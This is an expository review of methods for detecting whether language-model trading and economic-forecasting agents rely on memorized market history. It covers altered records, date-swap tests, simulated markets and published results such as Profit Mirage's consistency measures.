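With no noise, the driver has a weight of 1 and the bystander 0. With v = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and with v = 3 they are equal. A developer who scrambles earnings in the training data but keeps the old answers is therefore teaching the model to rely on other variables. This problem disappears if the developer sets the driver independently and the answer follows from its new value, because the bystander is then no longer informative.

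### Unlearning a link and leaving a memory unused

The learner in the four-quarter example began with no knowledge of the companies, so any link it formed between names and outcomes came from the table. A better table prevents or removes that link. But a language model has learned what happened to NVIDIA before anyone shows it an altered record.

Altered records make that stored outcome useless for the altered cases, but they do not erase it from the model. In the terms of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, training on such records might bring γ close to zero while L stays high. The model would have learned not to use its memory in this task. It could still correctly give NVIDIA's closing price in March 2022 if asked directly, and it might use that memory in its trading decisions again if a prompt was less like the training examples.

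An agent can learn the right answer only if somebody supplies or scores it. Li, Zeng and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that agents must learn why an outcome occurred once the outcome is no longer fixed.

Memory can also affect which trading rule a model chooses, not just a single trade. A model that remembers the boom in AI chips might write a strategy that buys whenever data-centre revenue grows. This strategy would pass tests with both kinds of edit because it depends on the figures and not on names, but its success in a backtest would still be due to hindsight.

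### Relations that hold in every environment

Another way to look for causes is to compare many settings without editing any single case. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the fact that the relation between an outcome and all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs other parts of the system. Their method tests every set of candidate variables on data from several environments, such as different experiments, and discards any set whose relation to the outcome differs between environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. With high probability, these variables are causes of the outcome.

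The training cutoff divides market history into two such environments. The outcomes a model remembers match real price moves before the cutoff but cannot match later ones, so recall fails the test of invariance, whereas the relation between earnings and prices could pass it.

The guarantee depends on conditions that markets may not meet. The set must include all the direct causes. If it leaves out interest rates, for example, the relation between earnings and prices may appear to change when rates do. The environments must also differ, because comparing identical ones cannot distinguish causes from other variables. Finally, interventions must not act directly on the outcome. This matters for edited price paths, which contain both an input, yesterday's price, and the outcome, tomorrow's price. *Profit Mirage* replaces some price sequences with random walks. If those sequences include the days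 on which the agent earns its return, the replacement changes the outcome (Y) as well as the inputs (X).

*Profit Mirage* cites Peters and colleagues for its measure of confidence invariance, but it treats invariance as a fault, while they treat it as a sign of causation. Both can be right, because a causal relation between earnings and prices should stay the same across environments, while an agent's confidence in a purchase should fall when earnings get worse.

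Veitch and colleagues also try to obtain invariance without editing cases. They trained classifiers to predict whether shoppers would find a product review helpful, using data in which 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful. On data where those shares were 80% and 20%, an ordinary classifier did worse than chance. Other classifiers were trained with a penalty for giving positive and negative reviews different average predictions. They did better than the ordinary classifier on the changed data but were somewhat less accurate on the original mix.

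The right penalty depends on whether the text influences the label or the label influences the text, and the wrong one made some classifiers more sensitive to sentiment. Even the right one ensures only that predictions are similar on average, so a single prediction could still change after an edit. It would also work poorly for company names. NVIDIA grew faster than most companies in these years, so penalizing the agent for treating it differently on average would discourage the agent from using growth. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when the irrelevant feature is correlated with the useful ones. Editing the name on a single file does not have this drawback.

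### When an edit supports a causal conclusion

The input that researchers edit must actually influence the outcome. *Profit Mirage* alters earnings as well as technical indicators such as the RSI, which summarizes recent price moves. If the RSI doesn't influence future returns, an agent is right to ignore a change in it, and a measure that counts the unchanged decision as recall is wrong.

Other drivers must stay fixed or change in a way that makes sense. The altered NVIDIA record fails this test. NVIDIA's businesses outside data centres and gaming brought in $0.92 billion of revenue in the real quarter, but the altered figures imply $1.64 billion, which is 78% more in a report that is supposed to be disappointing. An agent that noticed this might have a reason to keep buying.

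Identifier edits can go wrong in the same way. Feder, Wald and colleagues describe a carer who usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that rewrites another carer's note in her style may add a false reading. An editor who replaces NVIDIA's name must also decide whether to replace its product names, and each replacement may introduce new facts about the business.

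Researchers also need to know how the agent should respond to a change, or at least in which direction. "Weaker earnings" may be too vague a change to determine this, because a company that lost its customers and one that could not get enough parts can report the same revenue but call for different decisions. Feder, Keith and colleagues call the general requirement "consistency", meaning that different versions of a change must not have different effects.

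Finally, the altered case has to be plausible. If NVIDIA's revenue fell to zero overnight, an agent might suspect a mistake in the data and rely on what it already knew about the company. A smaller edit is more plausible but may not justify a different decision. An agent that remembers the real figures may also recognize even a small edit as false and distrust the file.

If these conditions hold and the decision changes in the right direction, the agent was using the edited driver, at least in that case. An unchanged decision is harder to interpret because it could come from recall, a fixed habit of buying technology shares, or a general reluctance to change course.

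Making similar edits to quarters after the cutoff helps to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent keeps its decision after 60% of driver edits to earlier quarters and after 30% of equally strong edits to later ones. It cannot have memorized the later outcomes, so the 30% measures how often it keeps its decision for reasons other than recall. Recall is a reasonable explanation for the 30-point difference if the two sets of quarters are otherwise alike.

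## How altered histories are built and checked

Researchers build altered histories by changing the text, prices or names in a real record. Every method keeps part of the record and breaks another part, sometimes by accident. Li, Zeng and colleagues use most of the methods in this table.

| Alteration | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an event | Name, date, prices and style of the report | The link between the event and the prices around it |
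| Replacing prices with an average | The typical price level | Trend, volatility and the timing of every move |
| Replacing prices with a random walk | Volatility, if the editor matches it | Trends, and the link between news and prices |
| Adding noise to prices | The overall shape of the path | Daily returns, which gain a false tendency to reverse |
| Resampling blocks of returns | Real returns, in their real order within a block | Dates, and the order of events across blocks |
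| Changing an indicator or a ratio | Prices and news | The formula that ties the indicator to the prices or accounts |
| Swapping a name or date | The figures | The cue for recall, and some true facts about the business |

*CAMEF* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama-3 8B to rewrite US economic releases, such as inflation reports and Federal Reserve minutes. The model summarized each release, rated its tone from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and wrote ten versions with different tones. It changed key numbers and phrases but was told to keep the format and neutral wording. This produced 9,130 altered reports from 913 weekly reports on unemployment claims.

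Replacing prices with an average is the crudest method. If the editor uses one average for every day, the price never moves, and any indicator that divides gains by losses divides zero by zero. A simple random walk, in which each day's move is independent of the last, looks more natural but lacks the calm and turbulent periods of real share prices. Its moves are also unrelated to the news in the file, so an agent may read about a profit warning on a day when the price rises sharply.

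Adding noise to prices, as FactFin does, can create a pattern that a trading program could exploit. A price that is too high today because of noise will probably be less high tomorrow. Suppose that real daily returns are independent with standard deviation s, and that the editor adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each day's price (on a logarithmic scale). The correlation between one day's return and the next is then

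−σ² / (s² + 2σ²)

Adding independent noise to each price makes successive returns negatively correlated, because a price that the noise pushes up tends to fall back at the next step. If the real returns are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 2%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1%, the correlation between successive returns is −1/6. A rule that buys after every fall would make money on this altered record even though it is worthless in the real market. Adding the noise to returns and rebuilding the prices from them avoids this correlation, but the altered prices then drift away from the real ones.

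Resampling uses only returns that really occurred. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) describes a portfolio agent that trains on the real data for ten passes, then on resampled data that is redrawn every ten passes. The resampling draws blocks of consecutive days, and a block that runs past the last day continues from the first. This was meant to stop the agent from overfitting one path. Each block covered 70–90% of the training data, which would do little against recall, because a language model could still recognize years of history in their original order. Shorter blocks hide more but interrupt more trends. The editor must also move the news with the returns, or the report of a crash will end up beside a quiet week.

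*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) hides the share, the date or both. Swapping a name instead of hiding it adds a risk, because the model may remember things about the new name. The test data can also be entirely artificial. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) tests models on series generated from mathematical formulas, which no model can have memorized. Those series contain no companies or news, so they can test forecasting from a pattern but not whether an agent understands an earnings report.

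### Three published cases

The appendix of *Profit Mirage* gives three altered records in detail. All three contain facts that fit together badly, which makes an agent's response hard to interpret.

In the NVIDIA case of May 2022, the altered figures imply the implausible growth in the company's smaller businesses noted earlier. Keeping those businesses at their real size lowers total revenue from $7.64 billion to $6.92 billion, which is still 22% above the year before but a clearly weaker quarter. The altered outlook of $7.50 billion would then imply 8% growth over that quarter, so the editor would have to lower it too. Even in the published version, the outlook is an odd signal because it is 1.8% below the quarter's revenue, whereas the real one was 2.3% below.

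The Tesla case is set on 19 October 2022, around the company's third-quarter results. Li, Zeng and colleagues wanted to turn a rising five-day trend into a falling one. The real closing prices were $221.72, $204.99, $219.35, $220.19 and $222.04, a rise of only 0.1% with a sharp dip on the second day. The altered prices are $239.09, $232.83, $226.11, $229.56 and $226.62, a fall of 5.2%. But every altered price is higher than the real price on the same day, by $4.58 to $27.84.

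The case also changes two technical indicators. The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent gains with recent losses. Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025), in *To Trade or Not to Trade*, calculate it over 14 days as

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + average gain / average loss)

A relative strength index (RSI) below 30 usually means that a share is "oversold", and one above 70 that it is "overbought". The MACD is usually the 12-day average price minus the 26-day average, with both averages giving more weight to recent days. A negative MACD means that the price has been falling.

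In the altered record, the RSI rises from 28.0 to 47.8 and the MACD from −18.26 to −0.93. The paper's text describes the original indicators as bullish and the new ones as showing bearish momentum. But its table labels the original RSI "oversold" and both MACD values "bearish", and the new MACD is much less bearish than the original because it is close to zero. The RSI change is ambiguous, since some traders buy a share because it is oversold.

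Editors should recompute indicators from the altered prices. Only five prices have changed, so they don't need the whole price history. Those five prices total $65.92 more than the real ones, so the 50-day mean rises by 65.92 / 50 = $1.32. For the MACD, the newest price has a weight of 2/13 in the 12-day average and 2/27 in the 26-day average. Each day further back multiplies these weights by 11/13 and 25/27. With these weights, the five differences raise the MACD by 2.64.

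The RSI also depends on earlier days, which the appendix does not list, but an upper limit can be calculated using simple averages. An RSI of 28.0 means losses were about 2.57 times gains. The real five-day path contains gains of $17.05, so total losses were at least $43.84. The altered prices add at most $3.77 to the gains, and in that case they remove $0.81 from the losses, so the RSI is at most 32.6.

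| | Real record | Published alteration | Recomputed from altered prices | Recomputed from a joined path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day change | +0.1% | −5.2% | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| 50-day mean | $274.17 | $271.63 | $275.49 | $273.81 |
| 200-day mean | $283.23 | $289.15 | $283.56 | $283.14 |
| MACD | −18.26 | −0.93 | −15.62 | −19.73 |
| RSI | 28.0 | 47.8 | At most 32.6 | Below 28.0 |

Recomputing removes the contradictions between the prices and the indicators, but the MACD is still less bearish than in the real record. The altered path starts too high, so the share appears to jump just before it falls. The last column corrects this by keeping the real first price of $221.72 and applying the altered daily percentage changes to it. The path becomes $221.72, $215.91, $209.68, $212.88 and $210.16, and the MACD, the RSI and both means fall. On the published record, an agent that followed the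 MACD would have a reason to stick with its decision to buy, and prediction consistency would count that as reliance on memory.

In the Apple case, set on 27 January 2023, the company's own data stay the same, including its rising share price and the 2 February date for its results, while the market data and news around it change. The technology sector's return goes from +4.2% to −2.8%, communication services from +3.1% to −1.7%, and consumer discretionary shares from +2.5% to −0.9%. The NASDAQ's 11.4% gain since the start of the year becomes a 3.2% loss, and the news now includes disappointing growth at Microsoft's cloud business.

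This record is possible but strange. The index would have to stand about 13% lower than it really did, and because Apple is one of its largest members and keeps its real price, the other companies would have to fall by more than 13%. An agent might sell because the sector is weak, or buy because a share that rises while its rivals fall looks unusually strong. Without a reason to prefer one answer, a tester can't say whether an unchanged decision is a mistake.

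### The missing outcome

NVIDIA never reported revenue of $6.92 billion for that quarter, so nobody knows how its shares would have moved if it had. Better data cannot solve this problem. A researcher could estimate how much shares fall on average after a disappointment of that size, but investors might have reacted differently that week.

Many tests avoid the problem by using no outcome at all. Prediction consistency, for example, needs only the agent's two decisions. CAMEF's developers found a way to do something similar in training. Their model turns each economic release and the price history around it into lists of numbers, and a penalty applies unless the true release is closer to that history than an altered release by a set margin:

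penalty = max(0, d(true text, prices) − d(altered text, prices) + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two lists. No one has to specify what prices would have done after the altered release. Removing this part of the training raised the average squared forecasting error by 37% for forecasts about one trading day ahead and by 34% for two days. But the penalty rewards a model for matching each text to its stretch of prices, which a model could learn to do by memorizing the pairs. The tests used only real releases, so they don't show whether forecasts respond correctly to altered ones.

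Keeping the original outcome is reasonable when the edit should not affect it, as with a new company name or a reworded paragraph. It is wrong when the edit changes a driver of the outcome, such as earnings, because it teaches the model that the driver has no effect. When returns are resampled in blocks, the editor can calculate what a trade would have earned on the new path, but only by assuming that the returns within each block would have been the same after a different past.

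An editor can also label by rule. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. As *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains, testers often can't tell whether a single output is right, but they can know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For the NVIDIA case, a rule might be

P(buy | weaker earnings) < P(buy | real earnings)

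where everything else in the file is the same. The rule gives a direction without a size, so it works better as a test than as a training label. If a developer trains an agent to sell after every weak quarter, the agent learns the developer's theory of the market. Shares sometimes rise on bad results because investors feared worse, and an altered record has no real outcome that could correct the theory. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which reports about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models, also warns that an edit can change the meaning by accident and that two different answers may both be acceptable.

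### Simulated markets

A simulator can compute the missing outcome. Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues tested trading agents on Simudyne Horizon, a commercial simulator that produces price paths with the statistical properties of real ones and pairs them with invented news of events such as cyberattacks and policy changes. They used it because they could not rule out that knowledge of past events was still helping the agents in ordinary tests, even though those tests covered periods after the models' cutoffs. A language model writes many of the news stories to explain price changes that have already happened in the simulation. This makes the simulation weaker than one in which changing the news changes the price.

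The same researchers compare simulated and real prices on average return, volatility, extreme moves, jumps and the correlation between one day and the next. An editor could run these checks on any altered path to catch the false reversals that noise creates, but the checks would miss a contradiction between the prices and the news.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that runs every choice open to the agent. Its market contains a dealer, trend followers, random traders, and one trader who has bought with borrowed money. Before a large sale hits the market at step 8 of 96, the agent must either make the indebted trader sell half of its holding or post a standing offer to buy. The better choice depends on whether forced sales or vanishing buyers would deepen the crash more, which varies between simulated worlds.

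The simulator ties each random number to a particular step and participant, so both choices face the same chance events and the comparison is a strict counterfactual. Lu and colleagues score each choice by how far and for how long prices stay below their pre-crash level, plus some trading fees. The agent's regret is the difference in score between the better choice and the one it made.

One study tested whether experiments help an agent decide. In one condition the agent saw only a description of the market and a summary of a run without a crash. In the other it could also make up to eight requests for experiments on a laboratory copy with the same settings as the final market but different random events. Across 24 new worlds, each used twice, access to the laboratory lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average regret by 57%, from 8.878 to 3.785. The number of best choices rose from 30 to 37 out of 48.

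The evidence for this benefit is moderate. The 95% interval for the reduction is 1.0 to 9.5, but a stricter test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.075. Luna's regret was 6.509 when Lu and colleagues gave it a fake laboratory that always returned the same results from another world. The difference between the real and the fake laboratory could be due to chance, so some of the benefit may come from general information about crashes or from using the tool at all. Technical failures left the comparisons for two other models incomplete.

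*CrashGym* does not test for recall because it generates new crashes in a simulator, so no model can have memorized their outcomes. However, the right answers depend on the simulator's rules. An agent that learns when to post a standing offer in this market may have learned nothing about a real one, and Lu and colleagues limit their claim to this one kind of simulated crash.

### Checking the edits

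The most thorough published check of altered financial text comes from research on misinformation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite news about US-listed shares from April to December 2025. The resulting RFC-Bench has 1,826 pairs of real and altered paragraphs. The edits reverse a direction ("rose" becomes "fell"), change a number, exaggerate the tone, or give a different cause.

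The researchers first ran automatic checks, such as requiring a rewrite with a reversed direction to be between 0.9 and 1.15 times the length of the original. One financial expert then reviewed every rewrite, and a second checked a sample. The second expert passed 53 of 55 reversals and 74 of 77 changed numbers, but only 38 of 47 exaggerations. Finally, two trained annotators judged whether each rewrite had followed its instructions, and they agreed on 93.7% of them. That figure also counts any rewrites that both annotators rejected. Agreement was lowest, at 84.6%, for exaggerated tone, where it is hard to say when emphasis becomes a new claim. The researchers settled the disputes or set the paragraphs aside, and kept 89% of the collection.

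Similar checks would have caught only some of the faults in *Profit Mirage*. A paragraph can read well and follow its instructions even if its figures don't add up or it contradicts a price chart elsewhere in the file. An editor therefore also has to check sums, recompute indicators and compare the text with the rest of the record.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether 14 language models could recognize the edits. When asked whether someone had manipulated a single paragraph, the models were right 45% to 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When given the original beside the altered version and asked to name the type of edit, 12 of the 14 scored about 85% or more. The second task is easier because it provides the original for comparison and makes clear that something has changed.

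These results suggest that a careful edit is hard to detect from the text alone, but they are weaker evidence about edits to famous events. GPT-4.1 came out before any of these articles appeared, so it could not compare them with anything it had memorized. A model that has memorized NVIDIA's real revenue for May 2022 can detect that $7.64 billion is wrong, even if the edit is well written.

### When a model recognizes an edit

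A model that detects an edit may behave differently than it would on a real record, which can distort a test in either direction. It might disregard the altered figures and rely on its memory, even though it would have used them if it had not detected the edit. The test would then overstate how much the model ordinarily relies on recall. Or the model might treat the task as hypothetical and follow the altered figures. It would then pass the test but could still use what it remembers in a backtest on real data.

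Some evidence supports both reactions, but none of it comes from trading. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, tended to follow altered medical evidence even when told in the prompt that it was implausible. So an agent may notice an edit and still follow it. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), summarizing earlier research, notes that larger models often prefer their stored knowledge when the text contradicts it, depending on how coherent and reliable the text seems. If trading agents do the same, a careless edit could itself cause the reliance on memory that the tester is trying to measure.

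The conflict may also have little effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. The main judge, itself a language model, rated texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true facts. Another judge found a gap three to four times as large. The researchers chose local facts because models were less likely to know them, so the effect could be stronger for a well-known share price.

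Testers could vary how believable an edit is to measure how much that affects an agent's decisions. *Task Matters* (2025) does this with general questions. A language model writes a convincing and an unconvincing version of the same false passage, and two other models check that the unconvincing version supports the intended answer and is implausible. If an agent acted on a believable fall in NVIDIA's revenue but ignored an unbelievable one of the same size, doubt about the file would explain this better than a fixed habit of buying.

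After the trial, a tester can also ask the model in a separate session what NVIDIA really earned that quarter. If the model gives the right figure, it could have recognized the edit, so the tester can analyse those cases separately. A wrong answer is less informative, because a model may fail to state a figure when asked and still treat the altered one as unfamiliar.

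## Experiments that alter the inputs and watch the decision

The simplest way to use an altered record is to show an unmodified agent the original and altered versions of a case and count how often its decision changes. Li, Zeng and colleagues did this with five trading agents and concluded that the agents mostly recite history. Their figures alone can't support that conclusion, because nobody measured how often an agent that read the records properly would have kept its decision. Later experiments with dates, shopping histories, headlines and invented indicators provide some of the missing evidence.

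### Five agents on altered records

*Profit Mirage* runs the test on ten large companies: Apple, Tesla, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Netflix, AMD and Salesforce. For each company, the researchers chose 30 dates with significant market events between January 2022 and June 2023. All five agents used GPT-4o, whose training text covers the whole period. The researchers edited events, prices, technical indicators and financial ratios, as described earlier.

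The paper summarizes the results with three measures. Prediction consistency (PC), the share of decisions that stay the same, has the formula

PC = (1/N) Σ 1[decision on the real record = decision on the altered record]

Here N is the number of decisions, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Confidence invariance (CI) covers only the M decisions that stayed the same, and compares the agent's confidence s before and after the edit:

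CI = 1 − (1/M) Σ |s(real) − s(altered)|

The input dependency score (IDS) uses the agent's probabilities for "buy", "hold" and "sell". It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

IDS = (1/N) Σ D(P(real) ‖ P(altered)), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log[P(a) / Q(a)]

The inner sum runs over the three actions a, and the divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Li, Zeng and colleagues interpret a high PC, a high CI and a low IDS as reliance on memory.

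| Agent | PC | CI | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 0.8213 | 0.8743 | 0.2766 |
| QuantAgent | 0.7789 | 0.8362 | 0.2941 |
| FinAgent | 0.7245 | 0.7781 | 0.3598 |
| FinCon | 0.7136 | 0.7522 | 0.3612 |
| TradingAgents | 0.6903 | 0.7016 | 0.3837 |

All three measures rank the agents in the same order. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since none of them measures whether the output changed for a good reason. CI also excludes every decision that changed, so an agent that switches whenever its confidence drops a lot can have a high CI, and the paper would count that against the agent.

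The CI and IDS figures suggest that the agents do more than recite remembered outcomes. TradingAgents kept 69% of its decisions, but its confidence in those decisions changed by 0.30 on average. If an agent's probabilities of buying, holding and selling went from 70%, 20% and 10% to one third each, the divergence that IDS measures would be about 0.30 (with natural logarithms). That is slightly more than the average for FinMem, which the paper considers the agent most dependent on memory. A few very large changes could produce the same average, so FinMem's probabilities may usually have changed less than this. But an agent that ignored its inputs would score close to 0, apart from random variation.

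The ranking agrees only partly with the paper's other test, which compared returns before and after GPT-4o's cutoff. FinMem had the highest PC and lost the largest share of its return, while TradingAgents had the lowest PC and lost the smallest share. But FinCon's Sharpe ratio decayed most and QuantAgent's least, even though FinCon had the second-lowest PC and QuantAgent the second-highest. If both tests measured reliance on memory, their rankings would probably agree more closely, but five agents are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

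### How much recall a score implies

Suppose an agent recalls the outcome in a share m of cases and keeps its decision in all of them. In the other cases it reads the record correctly, and a correct reader would keep its decision in a share q of them. Then

PC = m + (1 − m)q, and so m = (PC − q) / (1 − q)

The paper reports PC, but m also depends on q, which nobody knows. The table gives m for four assumed values.

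| Agent | m if q = 0 | m if q = 0.5 | m if q = 0.7 | m if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| QuantAgent | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.26 | Below 0 |
| FinAgent | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Below 0 |
| FinCon | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.05 | Below 0 |
| TradingAgents | 0.69 | 0.38 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

Li, Zeng and colleagues claim these results prove that agents mainly recite memorized patterns. Treating PC as the rate of recall assumes that q is 0, meaning that every edit should have changed the decision. If q is 0.5, FinMem recalled about 64% of its decisions, which would still be a serious problem. If q is 0.8, it recalled 11%, and the other four agents changed their decisions more often than a correct reader would have.

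The edits suggest that q was well above 0. An agent with three options changes its decision only if the edit pushes it across a threshold, and an agent that would already sell has no reason to switch when the news gets worse. Suppose that a third of the edits altered indicators that a careful investor ignores (q = 1), a third made mixed news slightly worse (q = 0.7), and a third clearly reversed the case (q = 0.3). The overall q would be 0.67, which gives an m of 0.46 for FinMem and 0.07 for TradingAgents.

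The right value of q can also differ between agents. An agent that weighs many notes from earlier trades has reason to react less to one day's figures than an agent that sees only that day. FinMem's higher PC could therefore come from its design, even if the agents don't differ in recall.

### Controls that would narrow it down

Running each agent twice on the unaltered record would have measured how much its decisions vary by chance. To avoid this variation and make results reproducible, *AlphaForgeBench* (Sun, 2026) has language models write strategies as executable code instead of choosing each trade. If an agent repeated its decision on only 85% of reruns, even pure recall would produce a PC of about 0.85 instead of 1. With q still at 0.5, FinMem's m would then rise from 0.64 to 0.92. Chance variation can therefore be mistaken for sensitivity to the altered inputs and lead to an underestimate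 of recall, so a rerun might have strengthened the paper's case.

The test also did not specify correct decisions, so a senseless change of decision lowered PC as much as a sensible one. Scoring only the edits that should clearly push the decision in one direction would have left fewer cases, but each would have been more informative.

The most useful control would have been to make the same edits to events after GPT-4o's cutoff, where the PC would directly estimate q. This test was feasible because the researchers had already run all five agents on July to December 2024 to compare returns. A PC of 0.80 on the later events would have left little of the 2022 PC to attribute to memory, while a PC of 0.50 would have supported their interpretation.

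### Changing only the date

In economic forecasting, a tester can ask the same question many times and compare the whole spread of answers. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses an identifier edit that changes the date but keeps the economic figures. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, with a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. Another gives the same figures but changes the date to 15 February 2030. Both prompts tell the model to use no knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002. A model that obeyed would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should match.

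The researchers tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. The models forecast the interest rate, inflation and growth. For each question, the researchers drew 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. Random variation affects both sets, so comparing them controls for noise, which *Profit Mirage* does not do.

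Eliseev and Seleznev compared two sets of forecasts by measuring the largest gap between the sets' cumulative distributions. They then shuffled the "real" and "fake" labels 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. All three models failed on all three variables, even after a correction for testing 80 dates. A model fails if the forecasts clearly differ on a single date, so failing does not by itself show how much of a backtest is unreliable. The gaps were most noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

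In November 2008 growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, all three models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession, and they forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than with the fake date, which was in 2030. With the fake date, they considered rising inflation the greater risk. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress of 2008, which the prompt had told it to ignore. DeepSeek, given the real date, argued from the low interest rate that a fall in output was the main danger. A reader who saw only that answer would have had little reason to suspect that the date had influenced it, but with the fake date the same interest rate led DeepSeek to the opposite emphasis.

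This is good evidence that the date leads the models to use knowledge from their weights and that an instruction does not prevent this. It is weaker evidence that the models recalled the outcome they were forecasting. The instruction set the limit three years before the forecast date, so a model could break it by using information that was already public on the forecast date. For example, a forecaster in November 2008 knew there was a crisis. Eliseev and Seleznev found only a few direct references to anything after the forecast date in the answers they read for November 2008 and May 2021.

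A second version of the test moves the limit up to the forecast date. The models failed this too, but the researchers can't tell whether the models knew the outcome or just knew far more about the surrounding months than the prompt contains. They call the second problem "context bias". It also inflates a backtest, because a model that forecasts next year will lack the same background knowledge. In one answer, Qwen3 clearly used foreknowledge. Asked to forecast July 2009 inflation as of August 2008, it relied partly on the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

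A model might also react to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Forecasts mostly moved much less than they had between the real and fake dates. But Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in two of the five cases tested, and its growth and inflation forecasts using February 2025 figures moved about as much as in the main test. Matching the months still left a large gap on other dates, so sensitivity to the month explains some of Qwen3's failures but not most of them.

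### Swapping a shopper's history

Shopping records include the choice the person really made, which an altered market history lacks. In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the logs of a video and shopping platform. A model is given a shopper's search, a record of the shopper's earlier activity, and about 14 products the shopper looked at, and must pick the one the shopper bought.

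Yang and colleagues tested whether models were relying on memorized links between searches and products. In 500 sessions, they kept the search and the products fixed and replaced the shopper's history with another shopper's history of the same length. They also ran the sessions with no history. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a model preferred the product the shopper bought to one the shopper only viewed, where guessing would score 50%.

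| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and real history | 83.1% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Search and another person's history | 68.1% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| Search only | 70.8% | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The models scored 11 to 15 points higher with the real history than with another person's, so they were using what it contained. Another person's history did little harm compared with no history, and only GPT-5.2 did noticeably worse with it, by 2.7 points. Unlike PC, this experiment can distinguish a useful response from a mere change, because the right answer is known.

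The experiment provides less evidence about memory. The models scored about 70% without any history, and the experiment can't show how much of that came from understanding the search and how much from remembering which products people tend to buy. The benefit of history also looks smaller when a model has to choose from the full list. DeepSeek-R1 named the purchased product 24.2% of the time with real histories and 21.9% with shuffled ones, while Qwen3 named it 22.7% of the time with real histories and 20.5% with shuffled ones.

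### Price moves and an unsourced headline

More recent models can be extremely sensitive to one input and indifferent to another. Wang and Saxena (2026) showed this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* with short market situations in which each model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and had to choose whether to buy, hold or sell. The situations combined nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%, with two kinds of position, one just bought and one 3% below its purchase price. Half of them included an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers gave every model all 108 situations three times.

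| Model | With the headline | Without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sold in 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sold in 100% of cases | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall, if the position was losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sold in 100% of cases | Bought after falls in up to 67% of cases with a new position; sold in up to 33% with a losing one |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Each percentage for a particular price change comes from only nine answers, but the headline's effect is far too large to be noise.

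These results show how much PC depends on which edit the tester chooses. If a tester changed only the price and left the headline out, Luna would keep every decision and have a PC of 1. If the tester added the headline, Luna would keep at most 23% of its decisions. DeepSeek would also have a PC of 1 for price changes once the headline was present, since it always sold. Wang and Saxena constructed these situations, so the models had no outcome to recall. Many investors would consider it sensible to ignore short-term price moves, as Luna did, but *Profit Mirage* would have counted this as memory.

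The reaction to the headline is less reassuring than a low PC suggests, because a careful trader might look for confirmation before selling a whole position on one unsourced sentence. A driver edit is meant to detect whether an agent follows its inputs, but an agent can follow them too readily.

### Acting on invented indicators

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tests this readiness on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. Each model could forecast a direction, ask for a web search, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts a forecast as a commitment and considers declining correct. All the dates fall after the models' training cutoffs, so the models cannot recall the outcomes.

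The main experiment tested 12 models on 24 cases, each an asset on a particular date. A thin panel gave the price, the change over the past week, one momentum indicator and a volume ratio. The full panel added more indicators and a label such as "bear market, volatile". Aggarwal then replaced the six technical indicators with values for the same asset from an earlier date. In a final version, he replaced every number and the label but kept the figures consistent with one another.

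| Panel | Commitments, all 12 models | Commitments, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Thin, real data | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full, real data | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full, indicators from another date | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full, everything from another date | 36.8% | 40.3% |

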